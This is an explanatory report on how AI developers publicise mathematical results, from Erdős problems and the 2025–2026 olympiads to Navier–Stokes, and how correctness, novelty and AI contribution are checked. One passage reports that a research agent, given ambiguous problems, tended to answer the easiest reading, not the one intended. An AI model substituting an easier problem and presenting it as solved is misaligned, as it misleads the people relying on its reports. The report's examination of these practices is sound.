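# How AI developers publicise mathematical results, and how those claims are verified

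## What does it mean to say that an AI has solved an open problem?

An open problem is a question with no known answer. AI developers, the companies that build and sell the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, announce solutions to such problems as evidence of what their models can do. These results vary greatly in importance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists several questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro answered in January 2026, and notes that mathematicians generally regard them as comparatively easy. The same list includes the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of it that he had found with the company's model Claude, and released the proof in a form that a computer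 can check. "Our AI solved an open problem" is a fair description of both results, but it omits most of what a reader would want to know, including how important the problem was.

### How mathematicians come to accept a result

A proof is an argument that leads from agreed starting points to a conclusion without a gap. According to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians regard proof as the highest form of certainty and also expect it to explain why the conclusion holds. Sometimes the answer to a problem is a counterexample, a single case that shows a general statement to be false.

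A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. Many of the problems that AI models have solved come from erdosproblems.com, a website where Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects questions that Erdős asked or liked. Sawhney and Sellke write in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" on that site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 problems on the list moved from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, and that for some of them the solution was already years old.

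Mathematicians usually post a new proof online as a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet reviewed, so at first only its authors vouch for it. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) covers the 32,944 mathematics preprints that appeared on arXiv between March and late August 2026. Among those whose authors disclosed a substantial mathematical contribution by AI, it lists 717 entries for named open problems, 510 of which the authors described as fully resolved. Jin, Ke and Sui had an AI model read the papers and accepted the authors' descriptions, so the 510 are claimed solutions that the survey did not verify.

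The authors next submit the paper to a journal for peer review. The editor asks specialists, called referees, to judge whether it is correct, new and interesting enough to print. Referees work unpaid and mostly without credit, and the process typically takes more than a year, according to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Terence Tao, 2026) describes two slower stages after publication. Other mathematicians digest the result and use it in their own work, and eventually someone restates it in its natural form for the textbooks.

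A few problems have a written standard for accepting a solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, has set aside $1 million for each of seven problems. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must normally appear in a refereed publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians. It must also answer the problem as stated in the official description. Before awarding a prize, the institute considers whether the solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier. Mathematicians ask much the same questions about ordinary results, though less formally.

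A computer can now do one part of this process. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalization, and a proof that Lean or a similar program has accepted in full is called a computer-checked proof. Lean is more reliable than a referee at settling whether a proof is correct, but the referee's other questions remain. Tao would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even after a computer has verified it. That is a reasonable demand for understanding, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

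### Six claims in one sentence

Suppose that in 1974 a number theorist called Amsel asked whether every run of consecutive whole numbers contains at least one that has no factor in common with any of the others. In the run 8, 9, 10 the number 9 qualifies: 8 and 10 are both even, but 9 shares nothing with either. Somebody puts the question on a list of open problems, where it sits for fifty years. Then a developer, call it Larkspur, announces that its AI has solved it. The answer is no, and the proof is a run of seventeen numbers, from 2184 to 2200, in which every number shares a factor with at least one other. (Amsel, Larkspur and the dates are invented. The arithmetic is real.)

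Larkspur's sentence invites the reader to believe six things:

1. The proof is correct.
2. It proves the statement that Amsel had in mind.
3. The result is new.
4. The result matters.
5. The AI did the work.
6. The success is typical of the model.

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) divide the evidence in a similar way in *From Solvers to Research*, their survey of AI and formal mathematics. They warn that strong evidence on one point does not make up for missing evidence on another.

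**Is the proof correct?** Anyone with a calculator can check the answer to Amsel's question by confirming that each of the seventeen numbers from 2184 to 2200 shares a prime factor with another number in the run. For example, 2189 is 11 × 199, and 11 also divides 2200. Most open problems call for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that one can inspect, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*. If Amsel had asked whether such runs exist at every length from seventeen up, no finite list of examples would settle the question. The evidence would then have to be a careful reading of the proof by specialists with no stake in the outcome, or a Lean file that outsiders can rerun.

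**Does it prove the original statement?** The number 1 divides every whole number. If Larkspur's translation into Lean fails to exclude 1 as a common factor, then every number in every run of two or more shares a factor with its neighbours, and the answer "no" follows in a line. Lean would accept that proof because it is valid for the translated statement, but it wouldn't answer Amsel's question. Errors of this kind are common. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran their research agent Aletheia, which works in ordinary language, on 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Human graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of its answers. They judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős had intended. When a question was ambiguous, the model tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer.

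A person needs to do a statement check here, comparing the theorem in the proof with the original problem. Amsel would be the best judge, or failing that, a specialist who knows why the problem was posed. Even a specialist may have to use discretion. For example, Erdős left several of his questions vague, and Adamczewski and Bloom had to choose the version of each that best captured its spirit.

**Is the result new?** A literature search can find an earlier version of a result, but finding none doesn't quite show that the result is new. Suppose that a 1941 paper on consecutive integers mentions the run from 2184 to 2200 in passing, three decades before Amsel posed the problem. A search for Amsel's name will miss that paper. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a program that looks for earlier versions of a theorem in two indexes, each with more than eight million statements. The indexes'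 coverage limited the results more than the program's matching did, since the forgotten originals tended to date from before the era of preprints. The few people who know the narrow field and its old journals are best placed to help, but they need time.

A new answer may also come from an old method. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small tweak that everyone had missed, and that experts can take a while to tell whether an idea is significant or repackaged work.

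Only specialists can judge whether a result matters, and they often disagree. Feng and colleagues propose a scale with five levels: results fit for a student contest, minor novelties, publishable research, major advances of the sort that appear in the top five journals, and landmark breakthroughs of a generation. The scale is coarse on purpose, to avoid endless disputes about the middle. For an outsider, one good sign is that other mathematicians had already written papers about the problem and obtained partial results. This was true of the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem about equal distances between points in the plane, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Amsel's question had no such earlier work, and a short program that tries every run in turn finds the answer in less than a second.

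**Did the AI do the work?** The finished proof would look the same whether the model thought of looking for a counterexample or a Larkspur employee suggested it, wrote the search program and asked the model to tidy up the result. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the prompts, the model's full output and a record of what people changed, all of which Larkspur holds. Jiang and colleagues would also ask who chose the problem, who supplied references and who decided which lines of attack to pursue. Feng and colleagues rate the AI's share of the work separately from the result's significance, on a three-level scale: mainly human work, real collaboration, and essentially autonomous work by the AI. They published the prompts and outputs for their own results so that others could dispute the rating.

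**Is the success typical?** If Larkspur gave its model 400 problems and it solved only Amsel's, its success rate (problems solved divided by problems attempted) is a quarter of one percent. The announcement may be entirely accurate, but a customer who expects the model to solve the next problem will probably be disappointed. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", and add that developers often do not disclose the cost either. Developers could publish their full record of attempts, or outsiders could test models on problems fixed in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom ran such a test, giving every model the same 68 open Erdős problems, no human help and at most $300 per problem. Outside tests require access to the model, but many of the best-known results came from internal models, which developers use themselves and have not released. OpenAI's work on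 the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow is an example. Jiang and colleagues observe that outsiders can inspect the manuscript and the Lean files but are much less able to repeat the discovery.

Anyone competent who has the proof and the original problem can check whether the proof is correct and whether it solves the problem as posed. Judgements about whether the result is new and important depend on a small number of specialists. The public relies largely on the developer, which has a commercial interest in the answer, to learn how much of the work the AI did and how often it usually succeeds.

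### Why mathematics suits publicity

Few other fields let a company show so conclusively that its product got something right. Feng and colleagues compare mathematics to a game with agreed starting points and legal moves, and a large supply of precise goals. The Leiden Declaration adds a commercial reason for developers' interest in mathematics. Computers can check formal proofs without human help, so developers can generate and check vast numbers of problems and train models on the results, hoping that skill at proving theorems will carry over to reasoning in general. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University traces corporate interest to a similar belief, that general intelligence will come from combining machine learning with mathematical precision. A company can then use a proof to advertise a product that people will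 mostly use to write emails and code.

The problems also arrive with publicity of their own. Many have a famous name attached, and some a cash prize.

A layperson cannot tell how hard an open problem is. Amsel's question and Fermat's Last Theorem can each be stated in one sentence about whole numbers, but a short computer program can settle the first, while the second took more than three centuries to prove. Feng and colleagues say that only a handful of people in the world may be able to evaluate a solution to a given research problem, and that an outsider may be unable to tell a major advance from a trivial one even when the proof is known to be correct. They think this gap has let exaggerated claims spread on social media. AI's promoters have an incentive to exaggerate, they say, but so do mathematicians, who gain attention by overstating how much AI contributed to their own papers. Their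 criticism carries some weight because they work for or with an AI developer. A reader who learns that a computer has checked a proof may well feel just as certain that the result is new or that the model found it without help, though the computer checked neither.

### False, misleading and uncheckable claims

If Larkspur writes that its AI was the first to answer Amsel's question, the claim is false because the 1941 paper had already answered it, and anyone who finds that paper can point this out. OpenAI's October 2025 posts about Erdős problems were wrong for the same reason. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes the literature search with ChatGPT, which had found solutions that were already in print.

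Larkspur could instead write that its AI answered a question that had stood for fifty years. This would be true in that the list had shown the question as open for that long, but readers would picture fifty years of failed attempts. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports Tao's caution that many of the easier Erdős problems never received serious study, and the same caution applies here. Nobody could refute Larkspur's sentence, though a specialist could supply the missing context.

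A claim that the model found the run without human help is harder to check. It may well be true, but if the model is internal and Larkspur keeps the logs private, no outsider can confirm or refute it, even if the proof is flawless.

Real announcements mix these. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own research whose solutions they had not published. OpenAI announced that an internal model had produced solutions to six of them that were "highly likely" to be correct. Feng and colleagues, whose employer competed in the same exercise, report that experts soon found a flaw in one solution and regard the other five as correct. OpenAI acknowledged that people had guided the model but did not disclose how.

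## How do developers announce mathematical results, and how does the press report them?

A mathematician with a new proof usually posts a preprint and waits for specialists to read it. AI developers publish papers too, but the public tends to hear of their results through an employee's post on X, an article on the company's blog, a call with reporters or a medal score from a competition. Sometimes a developer announces that it has results and shows them later. No referee reviews these announcements before they reach the public, so how much readers can check on the first day depends on which files the developer attaches.

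### Posts, blogs and briefings

Developers announce mathematical results in posts on X, which have room for a claim and a link, and on their own blogs, where they can explain the problem, describe the method and attach the proofs. On 1 August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems that, according to the company, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI models, noted that the post came with a paper, Lean files for the proofs, and a document in which the model reconstructed how each proof was developed. OpenAI gave a cost of under $2,000 for each result, but Willison pointed out that it didn't publish the prompts or say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The company called the ten results "a selection".

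Developers also cite mathematical results when they launch products. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in early September, the company credited it with resolving or making "substantial progress" on old problems in fields from group theory to lattice cryptography. That wording lists full and partial solutions together, so readers have to open the papers to tell them apart.

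OpenAI has also gone to mathematicians directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company held a daylong summit for them shortly after the August results, having planned it for months. At the summit, Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics". He described a future where AI produces so much advanced research that there is little reason to employ human experts, but he called that outcome unlikely.

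### The olympiad of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, to which each country sends a team of six. Contestants sit two exams of four and a half hours, each with three problems, and write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. In 2025 a gold medal required 35. The organisers have solutions before the exam begins, so a high score shows skill but adds nothing to mathematics. But a gold medal is far more familiar to the public than a research problem such as the unit distance conjecture.

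Google DeepMind had come close to gold in 2024, when its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, enough for silver. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days. Oliver Nash, who worked on that project, later told other Lean users that the team had promised to share nothing until the competition was over. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), Nash says this was because the event is for children, who should have time to celebrate before anyone starts "advertising corporate interests".

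OpenAI was the first developer to announce a result from the 2025 IMO. At about 1 a.m. in California on Saturday 19 July, early evening in Australia, where the students had competed, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei wrote on X that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the IMO. The blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces his thread. According to Wei, the model worked under the students' rules, with the same two sessions and no tools or internet access. It solved five problems and produced no solution to the sixth. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on the scores, which totalled 35. OpenAI had not entered the competition and ran this evaluation itself, but it posted the five proofs. A member of the Lean chat linked to them about two hours after the announcement.

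Wei and his colleague Noam Brown emphasised the method more than the score. They wrote that the model was a general reasoning system rather than one built for olympiads, and Brown called the result "even more significant than the headline". Anyone with enough mathematical knowledge could read the proofs, but nobody outside OpenAI could test the claim about the method. The model was internal, and Wei wrote that the company would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

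On Monday 21 July, Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that the IMO's coordinators had graded the answers by the criteria they use for students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the 35 points and called the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". The model had worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. Luong and Lockhart also disclosed that Google had given the model a curated collection of good solutions to other problems and had added general hints about olympiad questions to its instructions.

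The IMO's official grading confirmed Google's answers but did not validate the system that produced them, as Luong and Lockhart explained in a note below their article. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, IMO president Dolinar said that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used, whether people had helped, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Google had the advantage over OpenAI that the organisers had marked its answers, but the public had to trust both companies about how they had produced theirs.

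One of the coordinators doubted even some of the grading. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark AI solutions on the spot. Marking students' work is slower and involves a confidential marking scheme, input from team leaders and discussion among coordinators to keep the marks consistent. The coordinator names no company, so the complaint doesn't show that Google's marks came from the party. The proofs themselves also seem sound. A reader who commented under the post went through both companies' answers to three of the problems and expected them all to earn full marks.

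Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, objected to comparing the models with students. He imagined a human team whose leader gave the students several days per problem, rewrote the questions in a more convenient form, steered them away from dead ends, or let all six work together. The leader might also collect six attempts at each problem, submit only the best, and quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that often missed bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under these. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported AI score whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts the objection but gives it less weight, because almost all high-school students would still score zero with most of this help. That seems to be a good reason to find the models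 impressive, but it doesn't show which company's model was better, or how either would have done under the students' conditions.

### What the organisers had asked about timing

Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave different accounts of when the IMO organisers wanted AI labs to announce their results, and Willison (2025) quotes both in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that the IMO Board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received their acclaim. He said Google had since obtained permission to publish. Brown wrote that a board member had asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, that OpenAI had done so, and that nobody had asked it to wait longer.

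Mikhail Samin gave a third account on X, citing conversations with people involved in the olympiad. Samin wrote that the companies cooperating with the IMO had met its organisers on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. A news report of 21 July, *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025), supports the 28 July date. It reports that Google brought its announcement forward because of OpenAI's, while Harmonic, a start-up that also had results, kept to 28 July. The anonymous coordinator, however, remembers no formal agreements about AI participation, so the arrangement may have been informal.

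OpenAI was not among the cooperating companies, so Brown could have been unaware of the 28 July date and truthful about the request he received. The accounts conflict only on whether OpenAI posted before the closing ceremony ended, as a coordinator told Samin, or afterwards, as Brown said. The same coordinator, quoted in the online discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, said that the jury and coordinators generally thought the company's conduct "rude and inappropriate".

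Three headlines about the same two scores were all defensible, but a reader who saw only one would have thought that the AI systems had tied, that Google had won, or that humans had. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) presented the news as a race and noted that only Google had officially entered. Ammon News' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition*, a Reuters reprint, gave Google the medal and added in the same headline that OpenAI "also claims win". The news agency AFP led with the students in a report that Free Malaysia Today published as *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025). That headline was also accurate, because five contestants had scored 42.

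### The 2026 olympiad

AI systems matched the top students a year later. At the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, seven of the 666 contestants scored full marks. According to *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, an AFP report in The Standard, two Chinese companies were the first AI developers to announce results. The phone maker Huawei reported a perfect score for its system Celia, and the social media company Xiaohongshu reported one for its model dots-note-3.0.

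The procedure was more orderly than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit answers within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention and that the organisers graded the submissions. But outsiders still couldn't confirm that nobody had intervened, a limitation Dolinar had conceded the year before.

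By then a top score was much less impressive. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported giving the same six problems to four AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and said that all four scored 42. Das ran the test privately and described it on LinkedIn, so it is weaker evidence than a mark from the organisers. But if one investor could get the top score from four models, a developer could no longer use it to stand out, and open problems were now better publicity.

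### Announcing results before showing them

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI said it had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics, but it did not publish the solutions. Its announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, stated that an internal model, in training since 28 August, had resolved them in addition to the Navier–Stokes problem. The company said the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and had led to discussions about how to prepare the field. It said it would take advice on reviewing and communicating such results from the advisory group, nine mathematicians hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

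Announcing early can be useful. If a model is about to answer a hundred questions that people are working on, those people would want to know, especially doctoral students choosing a thesis topic. But a number alone gives readers nothing to check. Readers of the September statement could not look for a gap in a proof, compare a theorem with the original question, or search for an earlier solution. Without a list of the problems, mathematicians also could not tell whether a particular one was included.

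OpenAI released the proofs fifteen days later, on 6 October. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a public repository of results from the internal model, with Lean files for many of the proofs and more to follow. OpenAI had drawn on the advisory group's recommendations in deciding how to release the results. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company counted 372 results that either resolved open problems or made substantial progress on them. In September it had described the problems it counted as "resolved". The October total is much larger but also includes substantial progress, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure growth over a fortnight.

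### What was public on the first day

The table compares four announcements from the autumn of 2026. Two have already been discussed, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and its October release. The third is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge released on 20 November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The fourth is a pair of number theory papers that Google DeepMind posted on 2 December. One of them proves a case of a set of 1980s predictions about objects called class groups, as Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). A team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

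| Announcement | Channel | Paper | Computer check | Model available | Prompts available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes, 8 September | Call with reporters, X thread, blog post | Yes | Yes, with Lean files | No, internal model | Offered to two mathematicians; none in the blog post |
| OpenAI, October release, 6 October | Blog post and public repository | Yes, 722 manuscripts | Lean files for many of the proofs | No, internal model | None listed in the blog post |
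| Anthropic, Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | Release by Levent Alpöge | Unclear | Yes, 17 million lines of Lean | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, Cohen–Lenstra, 2 December | Papers posted online | Yes | Yes, for the main theorems | No, internal version of Gemini 4 | Unclear |

All four developers' announcements came with computer-checked mathematics, a great improvement on July 2025, when the public had proofs in ordinary language and the word of three former medallists. Evidence about the models has improved much less. In October OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power it used, and statistics on the problems it attempted, but outsiders could not put the same questions to the same model. Access alone would not have been enough to reproduce the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes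 about 10,000 agents working at once, and the company said the cost was in the millions of dollars.

### The Navier–Stokes headlines

The Navier–Stokes prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow of fluid can break down, and OpenAI's model proved that it can. The night before the news broke, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a result on a related problem, found with Alpöge, and alleged that OpenAI had taken up the subject after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denied using their work, and reporters had to cover both the proof and the dispute in one afternoon.

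Some outlets stated the result as fact. The clearest example is Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), although the article was a little more careful than its headline. It reported that Lean had checked the proof, then discussed why the result would matter "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) was equally direct, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) took the solution for granted and focused on the dispute over credit.

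Two news stories attributed the claim to OpenAI in their headlines but stated it as fact in the text. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, in Scientific American, opened by stating that someone had solved a Millennium Problem for the second time ever. Cade Metz's New York Times story, which The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), said that OpenAI's technology "has solved" the problem. The Straits Times also placed a summary above the reprint, labelled as AI-generated, which omitted "OpenAI says" and stated that the AI had solved the problem in 88 hours.

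In a sceptical article for The Next Web, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, Stan (2026) argued that a mathematical claim isn't a result until someone can check it. Stan contrasted OpenAI, which had described its proof on a call with reporters, with Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had published preprints and Lean files. A day later, the mathematics magazine Plus still framed the matter as a question in Freiberger (2026), *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*

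Stan's principle is sound, but the headline was already out of date. OpenAI (2026) posted its thread on X at 17:20 UTC on 8 September, with links to the paper and to a blog post that shared the Lean formalization. The Next Web's article is timestamped 20:03 UTC. Stan credited Axios for the account of the call and may well have written the piece before the links appeared. The thread shows what time the paper was shared, while the evidence for the Lean files is the blog post, which is dated the same day. By 9 September, a computer scientist writing in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) had reported that OpenAI had put its full results into Lean.

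The Next Web's second article, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, acknowledged that the earlier claim was "no longer true" but introduced a new mistake. It credited Buckmaster and Alpöge with solving a version of the related problem in which no outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's post, its own agents had solved that version, and the two mathematicians had solved the version with a force. Semafor made a smaller mistake when it wrote that OpenAI deployed its agents on 28 August. Training of the model began that day, and work on Navier–Stokes started on 1 September. Neither error affects the theorem, but the order of events and who solved what were both in dispute.

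The headlines also differ on who solved the problem, and readers take in one answer before reaching any evidence. Quanta's headline credited AI, but the line beneath it credited "Mathematicians at OpenAI". Semafor credited agents, and Howlett wrote that the "someone" was an AI start-up.

Most of the coverage repeated the figure of 88 hours too. It is accurate, but it measures the time from launching the first agents to the solution. The agents worked in parallel, so the total work was far greater than one agent would do in that time. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Formalizing the proof and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

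The press described the October release more boldly than OpenAI did. OpenAI had called its post *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and wrote of "new mathematical results". Gonzalez (2026), in *OpenAI’s mathematical breakthroughs roil the field*, called the hundreds of results breakthroughs. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, called the problems major, and Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, implied that the company had beaten the whole subject. Hardly anyone could have judged the importance of hundreds of results within a day, so "breakthroughs" and "major" were guesses, whatever later reading shows about individual papers.

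Reporters also differed on the details. Palazzolo counted 722 papers and Slashdot counted 372 results, because OpenAI had grouped its manuscripts by problem. Dent wrote that "most" of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, while Slashdot wrote "almost all". Neither phrase specifies the share, and the difference between, say, 60% and 95% would matter a lot to someone asking how much people had helped.

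### What developers gain

Mathematical results help to sell models that people use for other things. After their account of the olympiad, Luong and Lockhart announced that a version of the model would go to selected testers, including mathematicians, and then to Google AI Ultra subscribers. In the gold-medal thread, Wei mentioned that GPT-5 was coming soon but made clear that it was a different model. In October OpenAI reported that its average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its own subscription service. The comparison gives readers a sense of scale, but it also encourages subscribers to imagine getting a theorem in an afternoon, although the model that found the theorems was not on sale. The August post mentioned a programme giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to ChatGPT, which helps their research and may also turn some of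 them into customers.

Developers are also competing to hire mathematicians. Quanta Magazine reported in April 2026 that some were leaving universities for OpenAI and Google, or for start-ups such as Harmonic, Axiom Math, Logical Intelligence and Math Inc. Proving a famous theorem presumably makes a company more attractive to them, but it is hard to say by how much, since salaries and computing power attract them too.

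Investors are a third audience. When OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes* noted that the company was expected to file for a stock market listing within days. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Alpöge released the Riemann proof the next day. This timing is not evidence that either company scheduled the release of its results for investors.

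The developers give other reasons. Luong and Lockhart wrote of building tools for mathematicians, scientists and engineers on the way to artificial general intelligence. OpenAI wrote in September that it wanted to tell the world how fast AI was progressing and what to expect from coming models. In October it added that it wanted to put such abilities in scientists' hands, and promised to pay for workshops and conferences where people could study the major results. A company can sincerely hold these aims and also want to sell its models.

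OpenAI also said that it did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. The Next Web took this as a sign of doubt, reasoning that a company sure of its solution would want the million dollars. But the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait would have delayed payment, and the money would have mattered much less than the publicity to a company that had spent millions of dollars on the attempt. OpenAI said its purpose was to report "the substantial progress of our AI models". The Next Web also questioned whether a breakdown under an outside force would count, but the official description of the problem allows such a force in versions C and D, which are the ones OpenAI proved.

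## Was the problem really unsolved, and did it matter?

Checking that a proof is correct does not show whether the AI was the first to solve the problem. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but other people had solved them years before. Later models did solve open Erdős problems, first some minor ones and then some of the most famous.

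### The posts of October 2025

The episode began one evening that month, when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Thomas Bloom's website and stopped at problem 339. It concerns a set of whole numbers for which every large enough integer is a sum of at most r members. The question is whether the sums of exactly r different members must make up a positive share of all integers. Sawhney told Scientific American that several problems on the site looked too approachable to be open. He gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page, and it found a published solution on the first try.

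On 12 October the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck described this on X. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes his post, which called the model "superhuman at literature search". Bubeck put "solved" in quotation marks and added that GPT-5 had done it "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago", so the post clearly did not claim a new proof.

Sawhney had meanwhile contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, and together they ran the same search on every problem the site marked as open. In a post about the results, Sellke wrote that ten of the problems GPT-5 had identified were "listed as open", and reported "significant partial progress" on another eleven. That wording was accurate because the website did list the problems as open, whether or not anyone had solved them.

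Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, shared the news with a larger audience. He wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems that were "previously unsolved", and that it had also advanced eleven more. All 21, he added, had been "open for decades".

This post made finding a paper sound like solving a problem. "Found solutions" can mean finding them in the literature or working them out, but "previously unsolved" implied that there were no solutions to look up, so GPT-5 must have produced the proofs itself. The phrase about progress on eleven others also credited the model with advances made in old papers.

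Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found references he had not known about, and that "open" on his site meant only that he was unaware of a paper with a solution (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered Weil with "This is embarrassing." Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards." Both worked for OpenAI's competitors and had reason to welcome its mistake, but Bloom had no competing model. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised.

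The Decoder points out that Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had done and still used the phrase "found solutions". The wording was careless, but it is weak evidence of an attempt to deceive, since Bubeck had publicly explained the literature search only days earlier. More likely, each person shortened the claim a little and assumed readers had seen the previous version.

Bloom also wrote that GPT-5's skill at searching the literature was "already useful and impressive enough" without the exaggeration. Sawhney and Sellke's account, published a month later in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, supports him. It lists the ten solutions, but counts ten cases of partial progress, one fewer than the posts did. It also describes problem 848, which Sawhney and Sellke settled by combining a new idea from GPT-5 with earlier suggestions from three online commenters. The project therefore did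 produce some new mathematics, but not in the ten problems that Weil announced.

### Why old solutions stay hidden

Ten solved problems could sit on a public list of open ones because Erdős scattered his questions through more than 1,500 papers, and other people's answers are just as scattered. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem 490 and recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful question, then discovered that a paper had already solved it. Its title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", would fit many other papers.

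People usually search for an existing solution by guessing its wording or by following references from paper to paper. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that lists many other questions. That paper has roughly 700 citations, so checking them all would take a very long time. Guessing the wording fails when the solver was working on something else. GPT-5 found the answer to problem 515, which is about integrals along a path, in a 1984 paper on a broader class of functions that mentions neither Erdős nor the question. Christian Pommerenke answered problem 1043 in 1961, in a brief comment between two theorems. Even the paper's reviewer for MathSciNet, a standard database of mathematical publications, overlooked the comment, and most of the supporting work was in an earlier paper in German.

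Other answers were found in more unusual places. According to Scientific American, Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089 without its author realising. Liu notes that problem 397 was a question on the 2012 test China used to select its olympiad team.

Lists by other people have the same weakness. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems for testing AI, dropped a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of problems in group theory, because the literature already contained the answer. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, contributed one of the supposedly unpublished First Proof problems but had overlooked a partial proof on his own website, which survived in an internet archive.

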